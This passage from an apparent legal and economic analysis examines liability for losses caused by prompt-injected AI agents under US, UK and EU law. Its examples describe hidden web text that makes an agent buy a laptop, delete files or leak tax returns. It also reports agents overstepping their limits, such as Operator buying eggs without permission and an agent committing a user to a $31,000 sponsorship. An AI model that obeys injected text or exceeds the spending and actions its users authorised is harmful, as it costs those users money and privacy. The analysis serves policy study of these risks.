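Lawyers disagree about how far the law is settled. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) considers it largely settled that a user who hands credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is generally responsible for what follows. But its examples concern agents that exceed or misread their instructions, with no attacker involved. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats liability for a compromised agent as an open question, even though the association represents the banks that would benefit from Goodwin's answer. Lande (2026), writing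 for another law firm, warned that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. No regulator had applied the definitions to AI agents by November 2026, so a customer can't count on a refund under them.

The bank's burden of proof helps the owner of the stored card less than it helped the New York cash-machine customer. She disputed a fact, whether she had made the withdrawal. The card's owner would probably admit having given the agent access to it, so the dispute would be about the legal effect of giving that access.

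### Credit cards, delivery and business accounts

Regulation Z defines authority less favourably for the customer but gives them a second way to recover the money. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014), use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the person using it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone is acting for another person. An honest shop could well believe this when it receives an order from a customer's usual agent, but the attacker's shop could not, because the attacker wrote the instruction that caused the order.

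The customer may not need to win that argument, because a cardholder can also dispute a purchase that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The laptop never arrived, so the customer has a good claim even if the agent had authority to buy it. The card network's rules may give debit card customers a similar right. But these claims depend on how the attacker collects the money. If the agent had bought a $900 gift card from an honest retailer and emailed it to the attacker, the retailer would have delivered what the agent ordered, and the customer would have to show that the purchase was unauthorised.

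The legal limits would produce these results, before any extra protection from the card network:

| How the $900 purchase is treated | Most the customer would bear |
|---|---|
| Debit card, unauthorised, reported within two business days | $50 |
| Debit card, unauthorised, reported later but within the 60 days | $500 |
| Debit card, authorised because the customer gave the agent access | $900 |
| Credit card, unauthorised | $50 |
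| Credit card, authorised, but the laptop never arrives | $0 if the dispute succeeds |
| Credit card, authorised, and an honest shop delivers the order | $900 |

Businesses have less protection. Goodwin explains that state law generally binds a business to a payment order, even an unauthorised one, if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. If a hijacked agent at the accountancy firm completed that procedure and sent a supplier's payment to a criminal, the firm would probably bear the loss.

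Sometimes hidden text only adds a fake payment task to an agent's summary, and a person then makes the payment. In the United States, Regulation E wouldn't treat that transfer as unauthorised, because the person initiated it. In Britain, the payment looks much more like APP fraud, because a criminal deceived someone into sending money, and a consumer would have a reasonable claim under the 2024 rule. That rule is harder to apply if the agent sends the transfer itself and no person is deceived. The UK Treasury consulted on payments by agents until 6 October 2026 and had not responded by mid-November, according to Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software to merchants.

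A customer whose bank refuses a refund could still pursue the AI vendor. Stern and Greenwood point out in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a company operating a buying agent may legally be the customer's agent, with a duty to act in the customer's best interests. That duty could make it harder for the vendor to justify leaving the customer with a purchase made for an attacker. But a court would also consider the terms the customer had accepted, and participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many people would bring claims over small sums.

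### What the card networks decided in 2026

Card networks have written rules for AI agents faster than legislators have. Visa had introduced explicit requirements by April 2026, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. Under the October edition of Visa's rules, as described in Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a company that runs a buying agent must get the cardholder's consent and check their identity before the agent stores a card. The agent may buy only within criteria the cardholder has set, and an order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days.

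Visa also makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. In the battery example, the provider would apparently have broken Visa's requirement to stay within the cardholder's criteria, but the cardholder would still be responsible for the purchase. Visa sets no separate procedure for such disputes and doesn't explain how issuers should apply the rule. The rule can't take away a refund that federal law requires, but it could weaken a customer's claim to Visa's more generous voluntary protection.

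Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents. Mastercard handles agent purchases through a programme called Agent Pay, which gives each registered agent its own substitute card number and records what the buyer meant to purchase. American Express announced better terms for cardholders in April 2026. It promised to cover charges caused by a registered agent's mistake, provided the cardholder had approved the agent and the agent had sent a signed record of the intended purchase. It is uncertain whether American Express would count a successful prompt injection as a mistake.

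In a dispute, the loss usually falls as follows, by Chargeflow's account.

| Type of purchase or dispute | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Fraud claim, verified agent using a network's programme and substitute card number | Card issuer |
| Fraud claim, agent entering card details at an ordinary checkout | Merchant |
| Customer accepts that the agent acted, but disputes the item, price or delivery | Merchant, unless it shows that the order matched the instructions and the listing |
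| Payment in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency | Usually the customer, since there is no standard right to reverse it |

The AI vendor doesn't appear in the right-hand column because no card rule makes it pay. In its terms for ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI says it doesn't fund refunds or chargebacks (reversals of card payments) unless the law requires it. An honest merchant can therefore lose both the goods and the payment after an attack on someone else's model. A large merchant may be able to negotiate a contract that makes the agent's provider pay. If the agent used a network programme, the issuer will often bear the loss, so banks have a reason to press for better checks on agents.

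Some of the new protocols could prevent the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records of the user's instructions and the shopping cart. If the signed instruction allows one battery for up to $70, a $900 laptop won't match it, even if an attacker controls the model. A vague instruction such as "buy what I need for my laptop" would offer much less protection. A fake battery at $60 would match either instruction.

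Signed records also matter after a loss. Fortune (2026) describes how a retailer may recognise the company behind an agent without knowing which agent placed the order, while the payment service identifies the same customer differently. Even after matching these records, investigators need evidence that the user authorised that particular task. Anderson's argument suggests that banks will insist on such evidence if they have to prove authorisation, just as American banks installed cameras when they bore the burden of proof. They will have less reason to insist if the cardholder is responsible for whatever the agent does.

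But a good record won't always help the customer. A signed instruction to buy a $60 battery proves that the agent exceeded its authority, and under the debit card rule about relatives and co-workers, the customer is fully liable when that happens. The customer would also need evidence of the hidden text, which the shop controls and can delete.

### Why a leak is harder to refund than a payment

A refund rule works well for payments partly because few firms are involved. A British bank transfer has a sending firm and a receiving firm. Either can delay a suspicious payment, and the PSR can order both to contribute to a refund. An agent that leaks a file may send it by email, through a web address or in a calendar invitation, and the companies that carry it can't tell that it is stolen. The agent's vendor is better placed to notice the theft, since it may process every step, and a few large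 vendors supply most of the models. A law could make these vendors pay, but there may be no receiving firm to share the cost, because the data may go to the attacker's own server.

Payments also leave a record of exactly how much was lost. The customer with the laptop lost $900, and everyone in the dispute can agree on that figure. When a hijacked agent sends out a client's tax return, the accountancy firm can add up what it spends on lawyers and notices, but the client's loss of privacy has no obvious dollar value. It may be impossible to prove which leak led to a later fraud, particularly if criminals already had some of the client's details.

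Banks can often reverse a card payment, but nobody can undo the leak of a document. Compensation doesn't always depend on reversing the loss, since British firms refund scam victims even when the criminal has already withdrawn the money. That refund roughly restores the victim's finances. If the accountancy firm's clients were compensated, the attacker would still have their income, addresses and bank details.

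Refunds also need a source of money, and card networks pay for cardholder protection partly with fees they charge merchants. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* describes how American banks have tried to renegotiate Regulation E for Zelle, a service for sending money between bank accounts, because Zelle doesn't earn enough to cover the cost of fraud. AI vendors could add the cost of refunds to their subscriptions, but they would have to set the price without banks' long record of losses. Setting a price is feasible for purchases, where a spending limit also limits the refund. An agent with access to a mailbox has no equivalent limit, and a $20 subscription might expose the vendor to a claim for thousands of leaked files.

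## Who could prevent the loss most cheaply

Banks now bear some fraud losses partly because they can do more than their customers to stop fraud. Economists and legal scholars have generalized this reasoning into a test that puts a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. For prompt injection, the answer depends on the precaution. The vendor can usually make the model more resistant for less than anyone else, while the deployer can usually limit what a hijacked agent can reach.

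### Calabresi's test

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, quotes the book's premise that accident law should mainly "reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding accidents". Both costs count because spending $1,000 to prevent a $100 loss wastes $900. The cheapest cost avoider is the party that can reduce this combined cost at the least expense.

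In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff turned the idea into a test in which courts ask which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. The court makes that party bear the loss and leaves it to that party to decide whether a precaution is worth taking. The party needs both the knowledge to make the comparison and the power to act on it. If one party has the knowledge and another has the power, the court has to weigh their advantages.

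They also recall a thought experiment from the 1970 book. Suppose the loss fell on someone at random. Whom would that person find it most worthwhile to pay to behave differently? In the accountancy example, a client stuck with the cost of the leaked tax files would gain little by paying the employee to read emails more carefully, since the hidden text was invisible. The client would do better to pay the vendor to retrain the model, or the firm to restrict the folders. (Attackers could avoid the loss for nothing by not attacking, but the law rarely reaches them.)

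A warning doesn't necessarily make the user the cheapest cost avoider. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. To weigh that risk sensibly, a user who reads the warning would still need some reason to think they are that one user, and a close substitute for the product. The manufacturer also can't identify that user, but it can look for a safer design or develop a test that identifies the people at risk. If the product were a cosmetic with many substitutes, selling such a test with it might make the user the better judge. Even a perfect test wouldn't do that for a drug that is the only way to save the user's life.

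OpenAI's Elevated Risk label warns users but doesn't help them tell whether their own mailbox or habits make an attack likely. A tool that checked a user's connected apps and reported which ones a stranger could write to would give them much more to act on.

### The Hand formula

Courts more often ask whether someone was careless. The best-known formula for this comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a ruling by the Second Circuit, an American appeals court, about a barge in New York Harbor. In January 1944 a tug's crew and a harbor master adjusted the barge's mooring lines badly, and it drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody was on board to notice the leak, so it sank with its cargo of flour.

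Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

If an accident has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, the expected loss (P × L) is $10, so failing to spend $5 to prevent it is careless. When a precaution removes only part of the risk, its cost should be compared with the part it removes. Calabresi and Hirschoff add that the cost should be spread over every accident the precaution prevents. A $100 device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident. They also note that Hand thought these quantities almost impossible to estimate in practice.

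In the barge case, the victim was careless too. The Second Circuit held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. But it could recover all the damage from the collision, because an attendant could not have prevented that. A court could divide the property managers' loss in the same way. If the software company had limited its agent to one tenant's file, the attack would still have leaked that file, so the company's carelessness caused only the leak of the other tenants' files.

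Under the formula, a party that takes every worthwhile precaution owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the victims bear those losses. Calabresi and Hirschoff show that the opposite rule, under which injurers pay unless the victim was careless, would in theory prevent just as many accidents and leave the remaining losses with the injurers. With perfect information, efficiency alone can't settle who should bear this residual risk, so in practice the answer depends on what each party can find out and do.

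### An invented example with 10 million users

The figures in this example are invented. A vendor's agent has 10 million users, who together face 5 million attacks a year. One attack in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the user an average of $400, so users lose $20 million a year (5,000,000 × 0.01 × $400).

The vendor could spend $8 million a year on a defence that cuts the success rate to 0.1%, which would reduce losses to $2 million. Alternatively, every user could spend five hours a year checking the agent's work, which would cost $100 each if their time is worth $20 an hour. Suppose the checking catches half of the successful attacks. This is a generous assumption, since Anthropic's testers caught a far smaller share of dangerous commands.

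| Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's defence | $8 million | $18 million | $10 million gained |
| Five hours of checking per user | $1 billion | $10 million | $990 million wasted |

The vendor is the cheapest cost avoider. Users who don't check are also behaving sensibly, because the average user's expected loss is $2 a year and checking would reduce it by $1. If a user's time is worth $20 an hour, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than three minutes a year, or less than 18 seconds once the vendor's defence is in place.

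The defence stops being worthwhile if any one of these inputs changes enough:

| Input | Starting value | Defence no longer pays if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the defence | $8 million | Above $18 million |
| Attacks met each year | 5 million | Below about 2.2 million |
| Average loss per success | $400 | Below about $178 |
| Success rate with the defence | 0.1% | Above 0.6% |

The number of users matters too, because much of the cost of building a defence doesn't depend on the company's size. With 1 million users and the same risk per user, the defence would save only $1.8 million. The company would need about 4.4 million users to justify spending $8 million. A small developer may therefore be the wrong party to build this defence, even if it sells the agent, and should get it from the vendor that supplies the model.

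Users become the cheapest cost avoiders if their precaution is quick and the vendor's is expensive. Suppose the vendor's defence costs $20 million, but users could prevent half the losses by spending two minutes a year setting a spending limit. That would take time worth $6.7 million and save $10 million, while the vendor's defence would now cost more than it saved. However, the vendor might be able to turn on a sensible limit for everyone at almost no cost, which would make it the cheapest cost avoider again.

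Long checks can also make sense for people with much more to lose. If a user's agent pays large invoices and faces five attacks a year, and each successful attack would cost the user $50,000, the expected loss is $250 a year even with the vendor's defence. Five hours of checking would reduce that loss by $125 and cost $100.

### An invented example with one large deployer

These figures are also invented. A company has an agent that can read all its customer records. It faces a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $10 million, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. For $5,000, it can narrow the agent's permissions so that each task opens only the records it needs. This cuts the expected loss by 90%, or $90,000 a year, which is 18 times what the company spends.

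The vendor could hardly do this for $5,000, because it doesn't know the company's records. The deployer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider for this precaution, and would be negligent under the Hand formula if it didn't take it.

A good defence by the vendor wouldn't excuse the company from acting either. If the vendor made attacks on this company ten times less likely to succeed, the expected loss would fall to $10,000. Narrowing the permissions would then reduce it to $1,000. That $9,000 saving is still more than the narrowing costs, so both parties should act.

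Deployers can sometimes prevent the loss cheaply. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how people typed instructions that made a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot agree to sell a $70,000 car for $1. The chatbot was more or less ChatGPT with minor changes for selling cars. The dealership, or whoever built the chatbot for it, could have prevented this by not letting the chatbot agree to prices.

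In the invented example, narrowing the agent's permissions stops being worthwhile if the yearly chance of an attack falls below about one in 1,800 or the loss falls below about $556,000. The company also has to count the value of any work the agent can no longer do. If that work is worth more than $85,000 a year, the company should keep the broad access and accept the risk, even though the new settings cost only $5,000.

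When there are many small deployers, this loss too can be cheaper for the vendor to prevent. Suppose 20,000 firms each face a 1% chance of losing $300,000. None of them would gain by paying $5,000 to save $2,700. But if the vendor could design safe default permissions for $10 million that removed half the risk, it would save the firms $30 million in total. The accountancy firm, which has no security staff, is more like these firms than like the company with $10 million at stake.

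### Why the parties don't bargain their way to the best result

If the vendor can prevent $18 million of losses for $8 million, users could in principle pay it to do so. Any payment between 80 cents and $1.80 per user would leave both sides better off. Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people would always make such deals if bargaining cost nothing, no matter who the law first made bear the loss.

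One of Coase's examples was a man whose chimneys filled his house with smoke after a neighbour built a high wall beside them. Judges blamed the man who lit the fires. Coase argued that the wall and the fires together caused the nuisance, and that the economic problem was to find the cheapest change. Similarly, a hijacked agent causes a leak only if an attacker can fool the model and the owner has connected it to something valuable. A court therefore can't decide who should pay from causation alone.

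However, bargaining takes work. Coase lists finding the right people, telling them what one wants, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. In the first example, an average user would gain $1 a year from the deal, which wouldn't cover the time spent writing to the vendor, let alone organising 10 million others.

Users who haven't read the terms don't know that they bear the loss, so they have no reason to ask for anything different. Those who have read them can only accept the standard terms or go without. Users also lack the vendor's attack data, so they can't tell whether $1.80 is a good price or check whether the vendor did the work. The people whose information is in the user's mailbox aren't party to any deal. A large company with lawyers can overcome some of these obstacles, so its negotiated contract is better evidence of a fair bargain than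 a consumer's acceptance of the standard terms.

The law's starting point matters when bargaining is too expensive, as Coase concluded. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, describes costless bargaining as little more than a "convenient fiction" that Coase used to criticise other economists' reasoning. Coase's article is therefore poor support for the view that any terms users click to accept must be efficient. It also doesn't justify assuming that regulation would do better, since he warned that every solution has costs and that sometimes it is best to do nothing.

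### Being careful and doing less

A party can prevent accidents by taking more care or by doing less of the risky activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that liability rules affect these two choices differently. Under negligence, careful drivers pay nothing if they still injure a pedestrian, so they ignore that danger when deciding how far to drive. Strict liability makes drivers pay even when they were careful, which gives them a reason to skip a trip that isn't worth its full cost, including the expected injuries.

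An AI vendor takes care by training its model against attacks, while its activity includes how many agents it sells and which tasks it lets them do. A vendor liable only for carelessness could build every worthwhile defence and then extend its agent to bank websites without counting the remaining losses, so its price would be too low. Shavell (2024) adds that strict liability does the most good when an activity is still dangerous after everyone has taken proper care. He also objects to exempting common activities, so the popularity of agents would be no reason to exempt them. But so few losses have been recorded that it is uncertain how dangerous well-defended agents are.

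Users also choose how much they use an agent. In Shavell's example, a man who would get full compensation for lawnmower injuries has no reason to mow less often. Someone on a flat subscription with guaranteed refunds would likewise have no reason to give an agent fewer risky jobs. No liability rule can correct both the vendor's and the user's level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Shavell suggests that a charge on the activity could help, and an AI vendor could similarly charge more for riskier tasks.

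Shavell's analysis of what customers know bears more directly on disclaimers. Suppose restaurants don't have to pay for food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the bad ones, and restaurants take proper care. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that improves its kitchen can't charge more, because diners can't tell that it's safer, so restaurants take too little care. Shavell concludes that courts shouldn't then let restaurants argue that diners accepted the risk, even though diners knew about it in general.

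Most people who use agents don't even know the average risk of prompt injection, so on this analysis a general warning about it is a poor reason to make them bear the loss.

Vendors plainly haven't neglected security, although the analysis also predicts that they will if they have no liability. Anthropic, for example, has made its browser agent much more resistant to attacks while holding users responsible for what the agent does. The prediction probably fails because Shavell assumed many small competitors, none of which could affect customers' view of the whole industry. There are only a few large AI vendors, and each would lose business after a widely reported attack. Market pressure therefore gives them some of the incentive that liability would, but nobody outside the vendors can tell whether they spend as much on defence as the losses would justify.

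### The case for making users responsible

Some users knowingly accept the risk. Calabresi and Hirschoff compare assumption of risk, the rule that a person who knowingly accepts a danger can't claim compensation for the resulting harm, to strict liability for the victim. A baseball fan who chooses an unscreened seat can judge better than the pitcher whether the view is worth the chance of being hit. A developer who turns on an experimental agent for a test project that contains no secrets is in much the same position. Such users value early access, and a vendor that had to cover every loss might not offer it.

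This argument requires real knowledge and a real alternative, and Calabresi and Hirschoff complain that courts often applied the rule to people who had neither. The argument is weaker once a company turns the feature on by default or advertises it for everyday work. Calabresi and Hirschoff also point out that a manufacturer can expect people to ignore some warnings. A lawnmower maker that warns against mowing near rocks may still be best placed to deal with flying stones, because it knows people will mow there anyway. Anthropic can likewise expect people to use its browser agent on their email, despite its advice about other people's personal information.

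Users' control over what the agent can access is a better argument for making them bear the loss, as the large deployer's $90,000 saving shows. It justifies making users pay for the extra harm caused by access the agent didn't need. But an agent that answers email has to read email, and a user who grants only that access has no precaution left except to stop using the agent.

Vendors can also argue that liability would slow innovation. In the example with 10 million users, the defence and full compensation for the remaining losses would together add $1 a year to each subscription, which would hardly keep a useful product off the market. The argument is stronger for a small developer that a single $10 million claim could bankrupt. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that making drug companies liable could reduce their number or their output, but they would rather subsidise the companies from public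 funds than exempt them, because liability would still give the companies a reason to make their drugs safer. Subsidies for the largest AI vendors would be hard to justify, but there might be a case for using public money to help small developers buy insurance.

### The case against

The vendor knows much more about prompt injection than the user does, because it runs its own test attacks and sees some real ones across its whole service. Most users will encounter a successful attack once, if ever, and may not recognise it.

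The vendor also has the advantage of scale, because a single improvement to the model protects everyone who uses it, while users have to repeat their own precautions 10 million times. This is why the gap between the $8 million defence and $1 billion of checking is so wide that even large errors in the figures wouldn't change the ranking.

The vendor can also spread losses. In the first example, 5,000 people still lose $400 each after the defence is in place, and adding 20 cents to every user's subscription would cover them all. Posner criticises Calabresi for treating an uncompensated loss as an extra cost to society, because compensating the victim only moves money around. Posner counts only the expense of providing insurance as a real cost. His criticism is fair, and the benefit of spreading a $400 loss is modest. But for a small firm facing an $80,000 bill, predictable payments could be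 worth much more than their average cost, especially if the firm can't buy a policy that clearly covers hijacked agents.

Spreading losses evenly would make cautious users subsidise reckless ones. The vendor could reduce this subsidy by charging high-risk users more, an option that Calabresi and Hirschoff raise for manufacturers. An agent that only reads a company's own dashboards would then cost less to cover than one with a payment card and a public email address.

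### What legal scholars propose for agents

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that courts can usually assign responsibility for AI if the user had a high degree of control or the maker could clearly foresee the harm. Agents can make both uncertain, which is why some recent legal writing treats them as a hard case. Responsibility is easier to assign for prompt injection than for most agent failures, because vendors have warned about it in writing. A vendor would cite those warnings to show that users accepted the risk, but they also show that the vendor knew about it.

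In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that, for AI agents generally, foreseeing a type of harm doesn't determine how to divide the loss. Yao proposes that courts use the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised. In one case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000 without asking him. He had authorised it to contact people, but not to commit him to a large payment.

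The same method would work well for the customer whose agent ordered a $900 laptop. A complete record would contain the request for a battery, the hidden text and the order, in that sequence. But Yao's four cases don't involve an outsider who takes over the agent, so a court would still have to decide how much of the loss the company that failed to stop the attacker should bear. The vendor also usually holds the record. Yao would give the company that builds the agent a duty to keep detailed logs, check the user's limits and confirm important steps. Without such a duty, a vendor that kept poor records could make its customers' claims harder to prove.

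### Four ways to write the rule

Suppose the vendor in the first example has already built its $8 million defence, leaving $2 million of yearly losses. Its engineers then find a $500,000 improvement that would halve those losses. The improvement is worth making because it would save $1 million a year, but whether the vendor gains from it depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | Who bears the remaining $2 million | Vendor's gain from the improvement |
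|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Users | None, unless users could prove that leaving it out was careless |
| Strict liability | Vendor | $500,000 |
| Fixed half-and-half split | $1 million each | $0 |
| Safe harbour for stated precautions | Users, if the vendor has taken them | None, unless the list requires it |

One advantage of negligence is that courts already know how to apply it. Posner cites studies in which it reduced accidents, including car accidents, and criticizes Calabresi for condemning it without examining how it worked. But here a user would have to prove that an unpublished improvement existed and was cheap. An expert's report would cost far more than $400, and terms that prohibit class actions stop users from sharing the expense. Even a careful vendor could cause a loss. Haykel describes how Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without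 permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent this.

Strict liability avoids the need to prove carelessness, since the vendor compares the costs itself and keeps the savings. The economist Mario Rizzo favoured it partly for this reason. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, he argued that when technology keeps changing, courts can't reliably identify the cheaper cost avoider and need a more certain rule. Legislators would still have to choose who is strictly liable, and making the vendor pay for everything would be a mistake, because the deployer with $10 million at stake would no longer have a reason to spend $5,000 on permissions. The law could restore that reason by giving the vendor a defence when a customer gave the agent needless access.

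*Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises proposals that would make vendors pay in less direct ways, by treating a badly designed agent as a defective product or by making its developer give up profits it earned unjustly at other people's expense. Claims about defective design often require proof that a safer design was possible, so they would share some of the difficulty of proving negligence.

A fixed split of the loss weakens both parties' incentives to prevent it, even though sharing seems fair when both could have helped. In the table, the vendor would spend $500,000 and receive half of the $1 million saving, so it only recovers its cost and has no reason to act. A split works better when precautions cost very little compared with the losses. The large deployer would still spend $5,000 to save $45,000, its half of the benefit.

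Courts can instead divide a loss according to each side's fault. This avoids a problem that Calabresi and Hirschoff found in the older rule, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. If an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50, the injurer may do nothing and rely on the victim to prevent it. A vendor that can blame users for poor supervision may be tempted to do the same.

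Some American rules for dividing fault still have a sharp cut-off. Under a rule that bars recovery at 50% fault, the accountancy firm with an $80,000 loss would get $40,800 if it were 49% at fault and nothing at 50%. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tests whether mock jurors adjust the percentages to avoid such results when they divide fault for AI-related harms, including a data loss.

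A safe harbour protects a vendor from liability if it takes a stated list of precautions. Haykel calls this the "carrot" and gives outside audits and public disclosures as examples of what a company might do in return. A safe harbour would give small developers certainty, and it could make vendors publish attack data that they now keep to themselves. But attackers adapt faster than legislators can revise a list, and a vendor that had taken every listed precaution would have no legal reason to make the $500,000 improvement. The protection could instead expire each year unless the vendor passed a new test against current attacks, but users would still bear the $2 million.

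Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation, in which a fund pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. This suits thousands of $400 losses, which are too small to argue over one at a time. Each vendor's contributions would have to rise with the losses from its own agents, because a vendor that paid a fixed amount would save no money by improving its defences. Users might also take less care if they expected the fund to compensate them. Posner says that workers' compensation, an older no-fault system, may have increased workplace injuries in this way, though the evidence is unclear. A fund for agents could reduce that risk by making users bear the first part of each loss and refusing claims for losses that came from access they had no reason to grant.

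## European and British law: duties that a disclaimer cannot remove

The European Union has adopted strict liability for software makers, but only for certain kinds of loss. If a defect in a program released from 9 December 2026 onward destroys someone's private files, the program's maker must pay for the loss, whatever the contract says. The rule probably doesn't cover a purchase made by a hijacked agent. For that loss, consumers must rely mainly on payment and contract law, which limit what a vendor can disclaim but weren't written with prompt injection in mind.

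Suppose someone in Munich asks a browser agent to find a replacement laptop battery. The agent can also open personal folders on their computer. Hidden text on a product page makes it delete a folder of family photographs, send last year's tax return to the attacker, and order a €900 laptop that never arrives. A data recovery company charges €600 to restore the photographs. European law treats these three losses differently.

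### Strict liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble includes software used over the internet. It also covers free products if a business supplies them. The only software it excludes is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

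Member states must make sure that no contract term limits or excludes this liability towards the injured person. An "as is" clause or a $100 cap would therefore not affect a valid claim for the photographs.

The consumer would first have to show that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety, foreseeable uses, and other products that people can be expected to connect to the agent. Visiting a stranger's web page is a foreseeable use of a browser agent.

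The vendor's best reply is that nobody is entitled to expect perfect resistance, since vendors have said they can't provide it. A very low attack success rate would support this argument. A warning also helps the vendor, because courts consider how the maker presents and labels a product. But according to the preamble, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. If the vendor later releases a more resistant model, that alone doesn't make the earlier one defective.

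The directive makes the defect easier to prove. If the consumer presents a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as its records of the attack, while protecting trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Deleting photographs during a search for a battery looks like such a malfunction. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the consumer may need to show only that a defect was likely. The vendor can rebut each of these presumptions.

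If a defect and an attacker's act together cause the damage, the vendor still owes the full amount. However, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A vendor might argue that the consumer ignored advice to keep the agent out of personal folders. That would raise the argument about supervision again, but a judge would decide it on the facts instead of applying the vendor's responsibility clause.

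A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This defence fits prompt injection badly, because vendors describe the weakness on their own websites, and the defence doesn't cover a known defect just because nobody can fix it. A vendor might argue that the relevant defect was a new attack technique, but the test applies under the directive throughout the period in which the maker controls the product, and a vendor that can update its agent still controls it.

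### Why the photographs count and the laptop doesn't

The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim under it, so the accountancy firm could not. Whether a consumer could claim depends on what the attacker makes the agent do.

| What the hijacked agent does | Likely result under the directive |
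|---|---|
| Deletes private photographs that cost €600 to restore | Covered, if the agent was defective |
| Deletes photographs that the consumer can download again for free | No financial loss to claim |
| Deletes files that the consumer also uses for work | Not covered |
| Sends a tax return to the attacker | Not covered, unless it causes an injury such as a medically recognised psychological illness |
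| Orders a €900 laptop that never arrives | Probably not covered |

The victim can recover the full €600. Under the old rules, the victim bore the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The money spent on the laptop is a pure economic loss, because the consumer is poorer but nothing they own has been damaged. The preamble lists pure economic loss and breaches of privacy as harms that don't trigger liability by themselves. The consumer's bank balance accurately records a payment that took place, so it would be hard to argue that the attack corrupted the account's data. *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026), a notice from the Swedish parliament, does, however, describe a bill that explicitly covers financial losses that follow from damaged data.

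The consumer would do better to ask the bank for the €900 first. EU payment rules, like US rules, require refunds for unauthorised payments, though it is equally uncertain under both whether a purchase is unauthorised when an attacker influenced the agent that made it.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with losses like this one. It would have made carelessness easier to prove in claims about AI under national law, including claims for kinds of damage that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The European Commission withdrew the proposal and defended that decision in October 2026, after members of the European Parliament asked for the proposal to be revived (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

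### Which products and which countries

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Most of today's agents reached the market before then, so they fall under the old directive, and lawyers disputed whether that directive treated software as a product. A consumer could argue that a major update turned the agent into a new product. The new directive gives this argument some support, because it restarts the ten-year time limit for claims after a "substantial modification". But vendors change their agents constantly, and courts will have to decide which changes are large enough to count.

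An EU directive also takes effect through national laws, and many countries have been slow to pass them. With less than four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

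Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. According to Januschewsky, the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The Swedish bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline.

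The Munich consumer can therefore rely on the new rules for a newly released agent, while someone in Vienna may have to wait. Individuals generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive that their country has failed to implement, although courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as possible.

The directive leaves little room for national differences, but Finland will keep its rule that makers are liable even for undiscoverable defects. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals may also set a lower threshold for presuming a defect when proof is difficult, and it is disputed whether the directive allows this.

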